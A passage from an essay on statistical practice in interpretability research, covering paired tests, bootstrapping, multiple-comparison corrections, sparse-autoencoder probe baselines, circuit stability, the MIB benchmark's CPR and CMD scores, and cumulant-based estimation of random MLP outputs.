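$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

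where $n$ is the number of items. It is more useful than the p-value alone. With 60 and 40 disagreements, an exact version of the test gives p = 0.057 instead of 0.046, so it would be silly to make much of which side of 0.05 the result lands on. With 110 and 90, the result isn't significant, but the interval still allows A to be almost five points better.

A reader who sees only the two accuracies has to assume that the methods' errors are unrelated. The usual test for independent samples then gives a squared z-score of about 2.0, the same as in the case with many disagreements. Two probes on the same activations tend to fail on the same hard items, which can make the paired test more sensitive.

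AUROC doesn't provide a simple count of the items on which two methods disagree, but a paired bootstrap works for it and for almost any other score. The analyst draws 1,000 items from the test set with replacement, computes both methods' scores on that sample, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval. If the unit of analysis is a prompt or a model, the analyst resamples whole prompts or models.

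### What Pando's averages can settle

*Pando* reports average accuracies of 79.7 ± 2.1 for relevance patching, 77.9 ± 2.2 for gradients and 75.0 ± 2.3 for the investigator without a tool. These are 90% intervals, so dividing the half-widths by 1.65 gives standard errors of 1.27, 1.33 and 1.39. If the methods were independent, the comparison between gradients and no tool would be

$$z = \frac{77.9 - 75.0}{\sqrt{1.33^2 + 1.39^2}} \approx \frac{2.9}{1.93} \approx 1.5$$

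The same calculation for relevance patching gives about 2.5. The usual threshold is 1.96, so relevance patching passes and gradients don't.

The methods' results weren't independent, though, because every method used the same models and the same ten examples. The standard errors are large mostly because some trees are much harder than others, and a hard tree lowers every method's accuracy. The proper test takes the difference in accuracy between two methods on each of the 240 models and divides the average difference by its standard error. That standard error can't be calculated from the published averages, so they don't show whether gradients help.

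*Pando* reports results by depth, so we can compare the methods at each depth and then average the four differences, which removes the variation that comes from depth. The standard error for gradients falls from 1.93 to about 1.38 and z rises to about 2.1, while z for relevance patching rises to about 3.5. Pairing the individual models would probably make both comparisons more precise.

*Pando* tested 18 variants, showed the best from each family in its main results and didn't adjust its p-values for the number of comparisons. The gain from relevance patching is large enough to remain statistically significant after adjusting for 17 comparisons with the baseline, but on these figures the gain from gradients isn't.

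### Testing many layers and features

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately omits the adjustment for multiple tests to show what happens without it. The paper ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then correlated every component at every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, though the network had learned nothing. At that threshold, testing 50 features at each of 24 layers should produce about 60 such results by chance.

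The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$. Suppose five layers have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so it accepts one layer. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it accepts three. A researcher who wants promising layers for further study can tolerate some false positives, but one who claims that a particular layer encodes a property needs the stricter rule.

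Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy also inflates the probe's score, even if nobody computes a p-value. Suppose probes at 24 layers each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 200 items, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 85.5% on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, but it still favours the probe over a text-only baseline, which has no layers to choose from.

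The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and score only that layer on the test set. To test whether the best layer beats chance, one can also shuffle the labels, rerun the probes on every layer, record the best score, and repeat. Comparing the original best score with the best scores from the shuffled runs accounts for the similarity between layers.

### Sparse-autoencoder probes against strong baselines

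*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses these precautions to compare probes on sparse autoencoder units with probes on raw activations. The comparison covers 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with the model Gemma 2 9B. If the autoencoder's units correspond to the model's concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should outperform one that reads raw activations, especially when data are scarce or noisy.

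They used five kinds of baseline probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and tried ten settings of each. For every dataset, they picked the probe with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then repeated this with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the options. The difference between the two test AUROCs measures what a practitioner would gain from having the extra method, and it isn't inflated by selection because the probes were chosen on validation data.

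With plenty of balanced data, the process picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. There was also no meaningful gain when there were as few as two training examples or the classes were very unequal. When labels were wrong or inputs were shifted, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers chose one probe of each type in advance. The sparse-autoencoder probes still did no better, and on shifted inputs they often did worse. One unit detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

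Another team had reported a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. When all their probes read only the last token, the sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When those probes could take each unit's highest value anywhere in the text, while the baseline still read one token, they won on 19.6%. After the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to read, and chose between versions on validation data, the figure fell to 8.7%. They ran this experiment on 60 datasets, so the last drop amounts to only about half a dozen of them.

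The study is strong evidence against using these autoencoders to build more accurate classifiers. It is weaker evidence about whether their units match the model's concepts because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even the true concepts might offer little advantage over a well-tuned probe on raw activations. The study also found that, in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single autoencoder unit was about as accurate as logistic regression overall but did considerably better on sentences whose original labels were wrong.

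Equal effort also means giving the new method a fair chance. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last token's activation. With the last 50 tokens, they averaged 2.10, which was better than the model's own answers when it was given the full text. A comparison that used only the last token would have wrongly ranked the oracle below the model.

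### How much the analysis choices matter

An interval computed by resampling items covers only the uncertainty from sampling those items. Another team might make different reasonable choices and get a different score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for the auto-interpretability scores of sparse-autoencoder units by varying the source of the example texts, the random draw of examples, the model that describes each unit and the wording of the description.

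Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between units, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same unit's score when the choice changes. A value near 1 means that units keep roughly the same scores across choices. A value near 0 means that knowing a unit's score under one choice barely helps predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives results for two of the four scores tested. Simulation measures how well the description predicts a unit's activation on each token, and detection measures how well it identifies texts that activate the unit.

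| What changed | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus | Detection, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Source of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring units on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance, so the units that rank as "most interpretable" on a single draw are mostly there by luck.

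Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that comparing two autoencoder designs on one corpus and one draw is unreliable. How unreliable depends on what is compared, because noise in individual units largely averages out over the roughly 250 units in each experiment. The source of the texts affects averages more, moving Pythia's mean simulation score between 0.567 and 0.705. Two designs can still be compared fairly if they are tested with the same texts and the same describing model, but scores from papers that made different choices can't be. The largest difference between designs on Pythia also depended on the metric, at 0.44 standard deviations by simulation and 0.01 by another score.

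Circuits are similarly sensitive. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast way to estimate how much each connection matters. It multiplies the change in a connection's activation between two inputs by the gradient of the output. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the inputs. The researchers resampled the data 100 times, found a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

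$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

The average overlap score was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an average score of 0.799.

Changing the method's settings could change the circuit far more. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers compared circuits for completing a year so that it is later than a given one. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 28 shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each gave a different answer from the model on about 20% of inputs. This is the same problem as the many valid circuits in small networks, and reporting a circuit's error rate would not reveal it.

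The lowest overlap, 0.071, is less informative. It comes from the task of choosing the right name, where every setting produced circuits of at most 12 connections. These circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble each other.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and they describe the figure as tentative. The overlap index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail this test even if a core of connections appears in every resample. Researchers could report how often each connection appears, which would separate the core from the connections that vary.

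### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Shared benchmarks remove some of this freedom by fixing the tasks, data and score. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks are choosing the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its test set is hidden so that teams can't tune their methods on it.

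In its circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of nine sizes from the ranking. Let $m$ be how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer to an altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. Two scores summarise faithfulness over circuit size $k$, the share of connections included:

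$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A better method has a higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) and a circuit-model distance (CMD) closer to zero, but the two metrics can rank methods differently. A circuit that leaves out connections working against the correct answer can favour that answer more strongly than the whole model does. Its faithfulness then exceeds 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5, 1 and 3 at three equally weighted sizes, and another's have 0.9, 1 and 1. The first method has the better CPR, 1.5 to 0.97, and the second has the better CMD, 0.03 to 0.83.

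Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on the benchmark. These are the hidden-test scores for choosing the right name:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen 2.5 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
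| Bootstrapped selection of connections | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Scoring whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The bootstrapped method drops connections whose effect changes sign between resamples, which addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. Its CMD was among the best on most tasks it was tested on. Path scoring did very well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen, which shows why models are the right unit of analysis for a general claim.

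A method's CPR and CMD scores can't describe the same circuits. CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43, not 0.03. A method that leads on both scores has therefore produced two useful sets of circuits rather than one that is both strong and accurate. The tables also give no confidence intervals, and the hidden test for the multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, so differences of 0.01 on that test mean little.

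Newer methods have since overtaken these. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), published in September, reports first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR score of 5.6. Matching the model at every size would score 1. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of that method's lead on CPR came from faithfulness above 1. On the public test data, its own untuned method did worse than *Matryoshka attribution* on CPR but better on CMD, and the two were nearly tied on a third summary score. CMD is more relevant to explaining what the model does, so first place on CPR doesn't show that *Matryoshka attribution* finds the most accurate circuits.

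Relevance patching, which did best in *Pando*, also does well on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, averaged over three seeds, the method ranked first on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and second on the other two. The competing methods' scores came from the benchmark's original paper, so this wasn't a new paired comparison.

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, by swapping that value between runs. In the first results, sparse-autoencoder units did no better on this track than the individual numbers in the activations. In the competition, one team improved on earlier scores by using nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason to be cautious about that gain, because a flexible map can do some of the computation itself.

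### Error at equal computing cost

All these scores compare an explanation with the model's behaviour on some set of inputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center instead test whether analysing a network's weights can predict its average behaviour with less computation than running it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by their mean squared error after the same number of arithmetic operations.

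An MLP is a simple network that alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed function to each number in the result. The task is to estimate the average output of one MLP with known random weights when its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The obvious approach is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs.

The average output of a single unit can be computed without sampling. Suppose a unit receives a normally distributed signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and outputs the signal if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its average output is exactly $2/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.80$. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.12.

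Deeper layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. Wu and colleagues track the distribution through its cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and covariances. The later ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate how the cumulants change.
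3. At each fixed function, approximate it by polynomials and update the cumulants again.
4. At the end, read off the estimated mean.

Keeping more cumulants gives a smaller error and costs more. For a network with $n$ units per layer and a target mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, the costs grow as

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{cumulants: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

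The proof covers polynomial functions, a fixed number of layers and targets no looser than about $1/n^2$. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms beat sampling over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger for rare events, where sampling is weakest.

This criterion improves on faithfulness because a method can't do well by agreeing with the model on a convenient set of test inputs. The method has to predict an average more accurately than brute force would with the same amount of compute. The criterion also accounts for the compute an explanation requires, which accuracy and AUROC don't measure.

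The result doesn't yet extend to the properties of trained language models. Random weights leave most pairs of units only weakly related, so the algorithm can drop most of the higher cumulants, but training creates much stronger relations. Wu and colleagues also expect the error to grow with the number of layers. They need a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games or simulated environments but not for the text that people write. Someone would also have to define a belief or an objective as a formula before an algorithm could estimate its average. Even then, two networks with different mechanisms could have the same average output.
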